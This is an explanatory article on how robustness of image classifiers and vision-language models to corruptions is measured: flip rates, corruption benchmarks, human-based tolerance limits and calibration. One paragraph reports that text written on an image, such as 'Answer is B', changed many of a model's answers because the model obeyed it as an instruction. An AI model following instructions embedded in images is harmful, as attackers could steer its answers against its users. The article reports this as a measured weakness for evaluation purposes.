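Comparing only neighbouring frames can understate a lasting change in a classifier's answer. If a classifier labels the first 15 frames of a sequence "cat" and the remaining 16 "dog", it flips once in 30 steps, a rate of 3%, but it disagrees with its original answer on 16 of the 30 frames after the first. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every frame with the clean photograph instead, because the noisy frames are separate versions of it and have no natural order.

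As with corruption error, they divide each flip probability by AlexNet's and average the results to get the mean flip rate. Networks can rank differently on this score than on ImageNet-C. VGG-19 had a higher mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8), so it made more mistakes on damaged images, but its predictions flipped less often under tiny changes.

### Consistency of newer models

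Small, harmless changes still alter the answers of much larger models. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and it answered yes. When they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no.

They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 images, with eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels. Each shift changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. For 19% of the images, at least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer. If each shift had an independent 8% chance of changing the answer, that share would be about 49%, so the changes must be concentrated in a minority of questions. Both models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 may change their answers less often.

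The share of images with at least one changed answer depends on how many versions the tester tries, so it is comparable only between models that faced the same set. Wani and colleagues used one set of changes for several open models, including shifts, crops, rotations and written messages on the image:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Images with a changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0 | 19.9 |
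| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.7 | 39.7 |

The least accurate model was the most consistent, and within each family the larger model was more accurate but less consistent. Comparisons between families are rougher because each family resizes images differently, which makes a 16-pixel shift a bigger change for some than for others.

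The written messages should have a separate score. On Qwen3-VL-2B, a message such as "Answer is B" changed 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random letters and 4.3% for an empty box. The model evidently followed the message as an instruction, which is more a security problem than a vision problem.

Image classifiers have an easier task and can change their answers less often. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) reports that ViT-Base, a standard classifier, changed its prediction on 4.7% of rotated images.

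### When the right answer changes too

All these flip rates depend on the assumption that the transformation preserves the right answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, although Ahuja and colleagues write that turning an image upside down should "obviously" leave its label the same. A 6 turned 90 degrees clockwise also looks much like a 9 turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so a tester who allows both rotations has images that nobody can label with confidence.

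Mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the other side of the body. This shouldn't change a model's answer about whether the patient has a broken rib, but it should swap left and right in an answer about which lung has a shadow. A model that detects dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart points to the right, should classify a mirrored image of an ordinary patient as a case of it. Whether a mirrored X-ray is a fair test can therefore depend on the model's task.

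Mirrored writing is usually still legible with some effort, but it can spell a different word, as when "TIM" in plain capitals becomes "MIT". For a model that reads signs, the tester has to decide whether the right answer is the original word or the one now visible. It may be simplest to leave out images containing text.

Rosenfeld and colleagues dealt with this problem by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the questions before they rotated the images. The model separated questions whose answers depend on rotation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, from those whose answers don't, such as whether there are several elephants on a shelf. Answers to the rotation-dependent questions changed more often, as they should, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

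Rewording a sentence can reverse its meaning. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, give the example of "I do not like the movie". If a program drops the word "not", the review becomes positive, but the expected answer is still "negative". The test is then invalid, because a model that reads the new sentence correctly fails it, while one that overlooks small words like "not" passes.

### False alarms and how to reduce them

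Huang and colleagues asked people to judge test cases from four programs that replace or alter words, and found that 44% were false alarms. One program turned "a frustrating patchwork" into "a sparkling patchwork" and kept the negative label. Another replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about charging an iPhone.

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of their models' apparent failures by hand and judged 62% to be real. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. In one test, the program misspelt "capital" as "apitpul", which made the question unclear. Other false alarms arose when the program compared answers and counted "unknown" and a similar reply as different. If 62% of all the apparent failures were real, the average failure rate would drop from 18% to about 11%. This correction is rough because they checked equal numbers of failures from each combination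 of model, task and relation, however often that combination failed.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so some flips have nothing to do with the transformation. Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, and only 28% failed every time. A tester can measure how much answers vary on their own by running the unchanged input several times. Repetition does not remove invalid tests, though, because a badly transformed sentence is the same in every run and tends to produce the same false alarm. Among the failures that Cho and colleagues had checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a faulty transformation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real ones.

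Automatic filters can remove some invalid tests. Huang and colleagues built a filter called AEON, which compares the meaning of the few words around each edit as well as the whole sentence. Removing "not" from a long sentence barely changes the overall similarity, but it greatly changes the similarity of the nearby words. AEON also uses a language model to estimate how natural the new sentence is. It matched human judgement better than the alternatives they tried, but it still makes many mistakes. Its average precision in finding changed meanings was 0.69, where a perfect filter would score 1.

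*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the available labels. The study covers five programs that search for images a classifier gets wrong. It checks these images automatically with a network trained to compress and rebuild the training images. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data. The automatic checks classed 84% of the images as valid, and their results matched human assessors' judgments 78% of the time.

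Such a check is useful for rejecting meaningless scribbles, but it cannot establish that the label is still right. An upside-down 6 passes because it looks like an ordinary 9. Riccio and Tonella found that even valid images did not always keep their original label, so they treated label preservation as a separate question. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) does the same, with several people independently assessing each image. A tester can show people a sample of the transformed inputs without the originals and ask them for the answer. For chest X-rays, those people would have to be radiologists.

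## How severe a corruption is

A corruption benchmark usually gives each damaged image a severity level, such as 1 to 5 or low to high. The level can refer to the setting of the program that damages the image (such as a JPEG quality of 20), the change a person sees, or the accuracy the model loses. Benchmarks generally assume that all three worsen together.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, provide a way to check this. They applied ten corruptions at five levels to ImageNet photographs and compared the results with the originals using PSNR and SSIM, where higher scores mean a closer match. They also recorded the accuracy of DCBM, a classifier built on CLIP, which labelled 70% of the clean photographs correctly. Within every corruption type, each step up in level lowered the accuracy and made the images less like the originals. Between types,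 the pattern broke down:

| Corruption and level | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, level 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 56 |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24 |
| Large patches hidden, level 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47 |
| Gaussian noise, level 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5 |

The JPEG images are the closest to the originals on both PSNR and SSIM, yet DCBM got fewer than half as many of them right as it did images with light fog. PSNR and SSIM are only rough guides to what people notice, so a measure based on human perception would be better for deciding how much performance a model should keep.

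The harm also depends on the task. Small spots covering 2% of the picture, like dust on a lens, lowered DCBM's accuracy from 70% to 63% on ImageNet. On a dataset of bird species, they lowered it from 76% to 47%, perhaps because a small patch of plumage can distinguish two species. The position of the damage matters too. Wang and colleagues found that performance fell faster as they increased the damage to the main object than as they increased the damage to the background.

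### 49 changes to the picture

*VLM-RobustBench*, from March 2026, is the broadest test of the assumption on vision-language models. It has 49 kinds of change. Seven, such as flipping the picture, are either on or off, and the other 42 come in low, middle and high versions, which makes 133 settings. It tests 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It uses 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are closer to university exam questions. The main averages exclude two models that reason at length before answering.

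These are the average losses on MMBench for the three Qwen models that answer directly:

| Change | Settings | Points lost, low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging (upsampling) | 1.5, 3 and 6 times | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | strength 30, 80 and 180 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Pixelation | scale 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Glass blur | blur width 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
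| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50 and 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Across the nine models, low glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points. Cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered them by only 1.6 points, although the dark picture looks far more damaged to a person. An appendix puts the loss from darkness at 4.0 points for the Qwen models. That figure is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's other figures, but it is still smaller than the same models' loss from low glass blur. The largest losses for any one model were 33.9 points from enlarging and 28.8 from elastic distortion.

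The developers suggest that this happens because these models divide a picture into small square patches. Warping or resampling disturbs the structure inside each patch, while dimming does not. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Unusually, glass blur does the most harm at its lowest level. The usual program blurs the picture, swaps neighbouring pixels at random and blurs it again. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the only listed setting that changes between levels is the width of the blur. If the amount of swapping stays the same, a wider blur may smooth over the scrambled pixels and make the picture easier for the model. In that case the levels are partly mislabelled, and the result depends as much on the program as on the models.

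Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded changes caused at their highest level. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points and mirroring the picture by 6.9. The developers describe these changes as trivial, but they can change the correct answer. A model that correctly names the colour of a car in a colour-inverted picture gets no credit, so these drops are upper limits on the models' real mistakes.

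Higher levels tend to be more harmful. Among the 378 combinations of a model and a graded change on MMBench, the score fell by more than ten points in 2 at the low level, 9 at the middle level and 38 at the high level. But the loss shrank from low to middle or from middle to high in 30% of the combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If the level made no difference and the losses were random, this would happen in about 83% of combinations, because only one of the six possible orders of three numbers rises throughout. Many of these decreases are probably tiny, since even a fraction of a point is counted and sampling error can easily produce a difference that small.

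### Whether the model needed the picture

Losses were smaller on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, which might suggest that the models were more robust there. To check, the developers of *VLM-RobustBench* also asked every question without its picture. The score on this no-image baseline shows how far a model gets by using the wording, general knowledge and guesswork. Visual gain is what the clean picture adds:

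$$\text{VG}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}}$$

$A$ is accuracy. Relative corruption error is the share of this gain that a corruption removes:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{VG}}\times100\%$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with clean pictures, 58 with blurred ones and 57 with none. Blur lowers the score by only 2 points, but that is two thirds of the 3 points the pictures added, so the relative corruption error is 67%. Now suppose that on another 100 questions the same model scores 90 with clean pictures, 80 with blurred ones and 40 with none. Blur lowers the score by 10 points, but the pictures added 50, so the relative corruption error is only 20%. The small drop on the first set isn't evidence of robustness, because the model barely used the pictures and damaging them could hardly lower its score.

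Strong elastic distortion lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 25.8 points on MMBench and 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. Its visual gain, the difference between its scores with the undistorted picture and with no picture, was 48.2 points on MMBench but only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro. Dividing the drop by the gain gives relative corruption errors of about 54% and 104%. On MMMU-Pro, the model therefore did slightly worse with a distorted picture than with no picture.

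Relative corruption error is unreliable when the visual gain is small, because a few lucky answers can change the ratio a lot. Qwen3-VL-4B's relative corruption error on MMMU-Pro averaged −6.8% across all 133 settings, meaning it did slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones. It makes sense to publish the clean, corrupted and no-image scores alongside the ratio.

### Larger and later models

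Larger models were not reliably more robust in *VLM-RobustBench*. On MMBench, the smallest and largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of the settings. Reasoning at length didn't remove the sensitivity to corruption either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than the ordinary version on clean MMMU-Pro questions (50.0% compared with 35.2%), but its worst loss was also larger (23.1 points compared with 9.0).

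In October 2026, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues tested a much larger system in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They trained a small adapter to connect GLM-5.3, a language model that cannot process images, to the image-processing part of another model. The previous version, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion parameters. On all 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro, the system scored 62.9% with clean pictures and 41.9% with no pictures, a visual gain of 21 points.

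The strongest noise in *VLM-RobustBench* made no clear difference to GLM-5.3's score. Noise ten times as strong lowered the score by 21.4 points, about the whole visual gain. Making the picture 12 times as bright lowered it by 17.5 points. In a smaller trial with 180 questions, tripling the brightness did no measurable harm, but multiplying it by six lowered the score by 11.7 points. Harm can therefore stay near zero over a wide range of settings and then rise steeply.

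These results are encouraging for ordinary noise, but Lee and colleagues tested only changes in noise, brightness and colour saturation, not glass blur, enlarging, warping or flips. Their results therefore don't show whether models of this size still have the weaknesses that *VLM-RobustBench* found. An adapter attached to a finished language model is also an unusual design, and neither study covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

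### BENCH-C and the probabilities behind an answer

Many benchmark questions are useless for comparing robustness because every model gives the same answer however damaged the picture is. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BENCH-C, a test that leaves such questions out. To build it, the researchers gave three small models 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, under 19 corruptions at five levels of severity.

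For each model and corruption, they measured how much the answer varied over the five levels:

$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right)$$

$K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of levels at which the model chose option $k$. If the answers to a four-option question are A, A, B, B, B, then $G = \tfrac{4}{3}(1-0.4^2-0.6^2) = 0.64$. Five identical answers give $G = 0$, even if they are all wrong. Sui and colleagues kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models varied under at least one corruption. They scored these questions for variation and for how much their pictures and wording differed from those of questions already chosen, then kept the 849 with above-average scores. The resulting set exposes differences between models well, but it exaggerates how often corruption changes answers in ordinary use.

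They also looked at the probability a model gives to each option, because a model can keep the right answer while becoming much less sure of it. Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) uses two quantities. $C$ is the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen option and 1 if that option is right, or 0 if it is wrong. $S$ measures how evenly the probability is spread, from 0 when it is all on one option to 1 when every option is equally likely. With $\Delta$ for the change from the clean picture to the corrupted one, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

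$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The score runs from −2 to 1, and negative values mean the probabilities have become less trustworthy. Suppose there are four options and fog lowers a model's confidence in the right answer from 90% to 50%, with the rest spread evenly. $C$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the score is −0.40. If fog instead raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer from 50% to 90%, $C$ again rises by 0.4, but the formula adds a penalty for becoming more confident in a wrong answer, so the score is −0.63, though accuracy does not change in either case.

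All 13 models in the main comparison lost accuracy on average, from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL also had the worst RAS (−0.118), and mPLUG-Owl3 had the best (−0.049). But Qwen2.5-VL answered 55% of the corrupted questions correctly, compared with 42% for mPLUG-Owl3, so RAS is no better than relative mCE for choosing a model. In a smaller trial on 100 questions, GPT-4o lost 7.6 points and Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 8.4.

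Sui and colleagues' figures suggest that RAS detects little damage that accuracy misses, although they argue that revealing such damage is what the score does. Answers that stayed right had an average RAS of −0.019, compared with −0.709 for answers that went from right to wrong. Weighted by how often each case occurred, answers that changed between right and wrong account for about four fifths of the overall score. Ranking the models by RAS also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy, with no model moving more than two places.

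### When damage raises the score

Mild corruption sometimes makes a model more accurate. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on images with noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 23.3% with clean images and between 24.1% and 24.8% with each corruption. LLaVA-1.6's score rose from 26.5% to 30.7% with fog. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.6% on clean images and no higher with any corruption. Every corruption made all three models worse at reading text in images.

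Xing and colleagues suggest that damage helps a model focus its attention on what matters by hiding irrelevant detail. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, they found that LLaVA-1.5's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of a picture) became more concentrated as the damage increased. That fits their explanation, but attention can also be concentrated on the wrong place. They also suggest that these models may use different features from those that make a picture look good to people.

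Sui and colleagues offer another explanation, that damage makes answers unstable and some wrong ones become right by chance. On BENCH-C, 4.8% of all answers went from wrong to right, while 12.0% went from right to wrong. A weak model has more wrong answers that can become right this way. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 four-option questions right, and blur makes it answer 20 of them at random. It will still get about 25 right on average, so a few lucky guesses can raise its score. A model with 90 right answers would lose about 13 of them under the same blur.

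This would explain why the weak LLaVA-1.5 improved on MathVista and the stronger Qwen model didn't. All five corruptions helped LLaVA-1.5, but they were tested on the same questions, so the five results are not independent. Some gains may be pure chance. *VLM-RobustBench* reports gains of under half a point and draws no conclusion from them. GLM-5.3 gained up to 1.9 points under mild noise, but this was within the margin of error.

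Unstable answers and chance seem the most likely explanation for most of the small gains. LLaVA-1.6's rise of 4.2 points on foggy images is harder to dismiss, but the experiment has some strange results. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly 0% on ScienceQA's picture questions for all five corruptions after software had tried to repair the images, which looks like a processing fault. Running the clean images several times and repeating the test on new questions would show whether any of the gains are real.

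### What a pass at one level covers

Testing only the strongest version of each corruption saves time but can miss failures at milder levels. Suppose a developer accepts a loss of up to 5 points on MMBench. On average, the three Qwen models would pass at the high level of glass blur, with a loss of 4.1 points, but fail at the low level, with a loss of 7.0. They would also pass easily on JPEG images at quality 20 but lose 13 points on pictures enlarged three times.

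A pass applies only to the corruption and level tested, so a tester who needs to know how a model handles mild damage has to include mild levels in the test. The test report should give the actual settings of the program that corrupts the images, along with some example images, because "low" in one benchmark may be harder than "high" in another. If the program has several settings, as glass blur does, the report should also state which ones change between levels.

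## How much performance should be kept

After measuring how much accuracy a model loses in heavy rain, a tester still has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. The obvious rules for deciding this can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and under some of them a model can fail even though nobody could improve it.

### Five rules and three sign readers

Suppose three programs read speed-limit signs, which can show five different limits. A tester gives each program 100 clear photographs, then rainy versions of the same photographs. The rain completely hides the number on 20 of the signs, so a program can only guess at those and will be right about one time in five. People can still read the other 80. These are invented numbers of correct answers:

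| Program | Clear, all 100 signs | Rain, all 100 signs | Clear, the 80 legible signs | Rain, the 80 legible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| Good | 96 | 78 | 77 | 74 |
| Poor | 30 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

If accuracy must not drop at all, Ideal fails and Poor passes. Allowing a limited drop has the same fault. If the limit is 10 points, Ideal still fails because it loses 16, and Poor still passes.

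A fixed floor of 80% rejects Poor and accepts Ideal. But it also rejects Good, which falls two signs short, mostly because some signs were impossible for anyone to read. The same floor is too lenient in drizzle, where all 100 signs stay legible. A program that fell from 96 correct signs to 81 would pass, though all 15 extra mistakes were avoidable.

The tester could instead forbid any drop in accuracy on inputs where people are unaffected, which here are the 80 legible signs. Ideal now passes and Good fails by three signs. Poor passes again, because it reads legible signs as badly in clear weather as in the rain. A program that is equally bad on clean and corrupted inputs will pass any rule based only on the change from clean accuracy.

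A program could also refuse to answer, or warn the driver, when the picture is too poor. Ideal could refuse the 20 hidden signs and be right about the other 80, which is safer than giving 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. But a program that refuses every photograph never gives a wrong answer, so a test that allows refusals also needs to require a minimum number of answers.

A combination works better than any of these rules alone. For example, a program might have to read at least 90% of the legible signs, fail on no more than five of them because of the rain, and decline to read most of the hidden ones. Ideal and Good meet the first two conditions, and Poor fails the first. The right numbers depend on how serious a mistake would be. A dashboard reminder can be allowed more mistakes than a system that sets the car's speed.

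### Why the best possible score can fall

Ideal's lower score in the rain illustrates a general limit. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ the clean picture and $X'$ the damaged one. A program that adds rain uses only the picture and some random numbers, not the answer, so any information about $Y$ in $X'$ was already in $X$.

Now take the best possible method of answering from damaged pictures. Someone with the clean pictures could match its accuracy by damaging them first and then using the same method. The best possible accuracy on clean pictures must therefore be at least as high as on damaged ones:

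$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid X')\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid X)\Big]$$

Each side is the average accuracy of a perfect model, one that knows the probability of every answer $y$ given the picture and picks the most probable. Information theory has a matching result, the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;X')\le I(Y;X)$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that the picture gives about the answer.

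The best possible accuracy falls when damage makes pictures with different answers look alike. Suppose a test has fifty 4s and fifty 9s, all clearly written, and blur turns twenty of the 4s and thirty of the 9s into the same smudge. A model does best by answering "9" for every smudge, which is right 30 times and wrong 20 times, so the highest possible accuracy drops from 100% to 80%. The average information a picture gives about its label falls from 1 bit to about 0.51.

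Damage can also destroy information without lowering the best possible accuracy. Suppose one shape is always a 9 and another, equally common, is a 9 only 60% of the time. The best answer for both is "9", which is right 80% of the time overall. If blur makes the shapes identical, the best answer and its accuracy stay the same. Rain that hides only the sky behind a sign is harmless for the same reason.

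The argument assumes that the damage does not depend on the correct answer. Stojnić and colleagues broke this assumption when they recompressed ImageNet so that an image's JPEG setting partly indicated its class, which added a new clue to the files. The same limit applies to repair software. A denoising program works only from $X'$, so it can make the picture easier for a particular model but cannot raise the best possible accuracy.

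Real models do not use all the information in a picture, so they can improve when some of it disappears. Suppose a model reads only 70 of 100 clean digits correctly because it mistakes specks of dust for pen strokes. Slight blur makes five digits unreadable, which lowers the best possible score, but it also removes the specks, and the model now reads 75 correctly.

For the same reason, the information limit explains only part of a typical loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recovered most of the points that a vision-language model lost to JPEG compression on one test by retraining alone, so most of that loss was avoidable. Another way to check whether the information survives is to test people. If they can read a damaged sign, the information must still be there, but if they can't, it may be gone or in a form that people don't notice.

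### Setting the limit by what people can see

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the human comparison into a test that a program can run. They first needed a common measure of damage, because a setting of 3 for frost has nothing to do with a setting of 3 for blur. Their measure, visual change, compares the original image $x$ with the altered image $x'$:

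$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \text{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \text{VIF}(x,x')>1\\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

VSNR and VIF are existing image-quality scores. VSNR is infinite when people cannot see the change. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, lower for a degraded one and above 1 for an improved one. A visual change of 0 therefore means no visible harm, and a value near 1 means that very little of the original's visual information survives.

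Hu and colleagues then defined two requirements. Correctness-preservation says that a model's performance must not fall while the visual change stays within a limit $t_c$:

$$m(f,f^*,P_{T,t_c})\;\ge\;m(f,f^*,P_X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $f^*$ gives the true labels, and $m$ is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. $P_X$ is the distribution of original images, and $P_{T,t_c}$ is the distribution of images altered by a transformation $T$ with a visual change of at most $t_c$.

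Prediction-preservation sets a target for prediction consistency, $s$, and so needs no labels:

$$s(f,P_{T,t_p})\;\ge\;s(f,P_{T,\epsilon}),\qquad s=1-\mathbb{E}\big[d(f(x),f(x'))\big]$$

The distance $d$ is 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they differ, and $t_p$ is the limit for this requirement. The right-hand side of the inequality uses barely altered images, with a visual change of at most $\epsilon$, because comparing the originals with themselves would set the target at 100%, which might be unattainable.

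The limit is the visual change at which people's accuracy, or the consistency of their answers, drops by a statistically significant amount. To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant had to choose "car" or "not car". The researchers selected eight transformations with the help of a checklist of camera hazards. For each one, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs, and five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

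| Transformation | Limit for correctness ($t_c$) | Limit for consistency ($t_p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a model's accuracy must not drop at visual changes up to 0.84, and its answers must not become less consistent at changes up to 0.91. For brightness, the paper's text also gives limits of 0.80 and 0.86. These limits show that people tolerate a lot of damage when they see an image only at a glance. ImageNet-C's images with frost, Gaussian noise and defocus blur do not cover the full range people can handle, while its brightness changes go beyond it.

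### What the 13 models did

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on the car task. Some were tested on ImageNet photographs and others on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures for which they measured human limits separately. No model met the requirements with 95% confidence.

Gaussian noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, from 99.53% to 99.08%. The largest drop was about 8 points, from 99.4% to 91.3%, for a CIFAR-10 model tested with altered contrast. The ImageNet models all lost less than 1 point. Telling cars from everything else is easy for these models, so the results are weak evidence about harder tasks.

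The statistical test is also very strict. A model passes only if

$$\hat\Delta+1.645\,\sigma\le 0$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the measured drop and $\sigma$ is its standard error. For ResNet-50 with noise, the left-hand side is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.45 points. The test therefore could not rule out a drop of up to 1.45 points, though it also could not rule out no drop at all. A model whose true drop is exactly zero would pass only about one time in twenty. To pass reliably, a model would have to do better on damaged images than on clean ones. Allowing a small loss, such as half a point, would make the requirement achievable.

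Comparing a model with its own baseline also produces some odd rankings. In Hu and colleagues' results for Gaussian noise, a large network (ResNeXt-101 with extra training on altered images) kept 99.7% of its labels, the most of the six models. They still describe its predictions as inconsistent, and it ranked fifth for prediction-preservation because its target was 99.8%, while most of the others had a target of 99.6%.

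The example used to illustrate correctness-preservation has the same weakness as the Poor sign reader. ResNet-50 gets one of three original photographs right and a third of the brightened and darkened versions, so it meets the requirement with an accuracy of 33%. A developer who uses this method should also set a minimum accuracy.

### Is human performance the right standard?

One objection to using human performance as the standard is that it is too hard to match. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the comparison is fair. They also suggest, without testing it, that training on a wider range of damage might help models meet the standard. It is more attainable now that some models match people even on unfamiliar distortions.

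Human performance can also be too low a standard. Matching online workers at reading blurred chest X-rays is no basis for approving a diagnostic program. Radiologists would be a better comparison. For some tasks, such as finding a faint signal in noise, a machine may be able to beat any person, so human performance is at best a minimum.

A harder problem arises when a model uses details that people miss. Suppose a model distinguishes two fabrics by faint stripes that JPEG compression removes. People never noticed the stripes, so compression does not affect their answers, and under the rule it should not affect the model's either. But without the stripes, the model's accuracy has to fall. A model that never learned to use the stripes would pass, despite being less accurate on the clean images and no more accurate on the compressed ones. It would make more sense to compare the model's accuracy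 with people's on the same damaged images. That would also exclude a model that is inaccurate on both clean and damaged images.

The results depend on how long participants can look at each picture. People given several seconds may recognise cars that they miss in a fifth of a second. Hu and colleagues kept the viewing time short to make the comparison with machines fairer, and a driver often has only a glance. But somebody checking insurance photographs can take as long as necessary, so a limit for that job should be based on results from people who could look for as long as they wanted.

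With fewer participants, a real decline in human accuracy is harder to detect, so the limit may come out too high. The limit is also an average over many photographs, so a frosted picture with a visual change of 0.8 is within the tolerated range even if the frost covers the whole car. Such pictures could explain some of the small drops in the models' accuracy, because people make a few mistakes within the range too.

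Visual change scores are not comparable across transformations either. If equal scores meant equal difficulty for people, the eight limits would be similar, but they run from 0.48 to 0.98, so each transformation needs its own experiment. The limits also apply only to similar images and the same task. For frost, the limit for correctness was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Within ImageNet, Hu and colleagues got similar results with random subsets of their photographs, so a company could probably reuse its limits for new pictures from the same cameras.

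This means the method takes a lot of people's time, though less than it may seem. Hu and colleagues point out that 5,000 judgements at 0.2 seconds each take only 1,000 seconds per transformation, compared with about 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. The 1,000 seconds leaves out the time people need to answer and the judgements of the original images, but the difference would still be large.

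The same idea should work for speech. A tester could find the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which listeners transcribe as well as they do in quiet, then require a recogniser's word error rate to stay within a stated limit at that ratio and above.

### Confidence and refusal

A refusal rule works only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Most classifiers give each answer a confidence, and a model is calibrated if that number matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

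$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

The tester sorts the $N$ answers into groups with similar confidence. Group $b$ has $n_b$ answers, an accuracy of $\text{acc}_b$ and an average confidence of $\text{conf}_b$.

Here is an invented sign reader on 1,000 clear photographs and on foggy versions of them:

| Condition | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
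| Clear | 95% | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Clear | 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Fog | 95% | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Fog | 60% | 500 | 200 | 40% |

On clear photographs the calibration error is zero. In fog it is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 20 = 22.5 percentage points. The reader's confidence falls in fog, but by much less than its accuracy, which drops from 88% to 55%.

Suppose the developer tells the program to refuse whenever its confidence is below 90%. In clear weather it answers 800 times and makes 40 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. In fog it answers 500 times and makes 150 mistakes, an error rate of 30%. The program refuses more often in fog, but the driver still gets almost four times as many wrong answers.

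The developer could recalibrate the program on foggy photographs, so that it reports 70% confidence instead of 95% and 40% instead of 60%. The calibration error in fog is then zero, but the program refuses every foggy photograph because its confidence never reaches 90%. Refusing is safe and may be the right behaviour, but it makes the program useless in fog. To answer some foggy photographs reliably, the program would need confidence scores that separate its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply, which calibration alone does not provide. A test should therefore report the share of inputs the model answers and its error rate on those answers, at each severity, with the threshold the product will use.

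Real models can be even worse calibrated on heavily damaged inputs. In the traffic-sign experiment by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the heaviest snow and rain was larger than in this invented example.

Checking whether an answer stays the same under small changes may work better. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the stability of small models' answers predicted whether Gemini would be correct more accurately than Gemini's own confidence did. But their experiment used mild changes, and a model can keep giving the same wrong answer when a picture is badly damaged.

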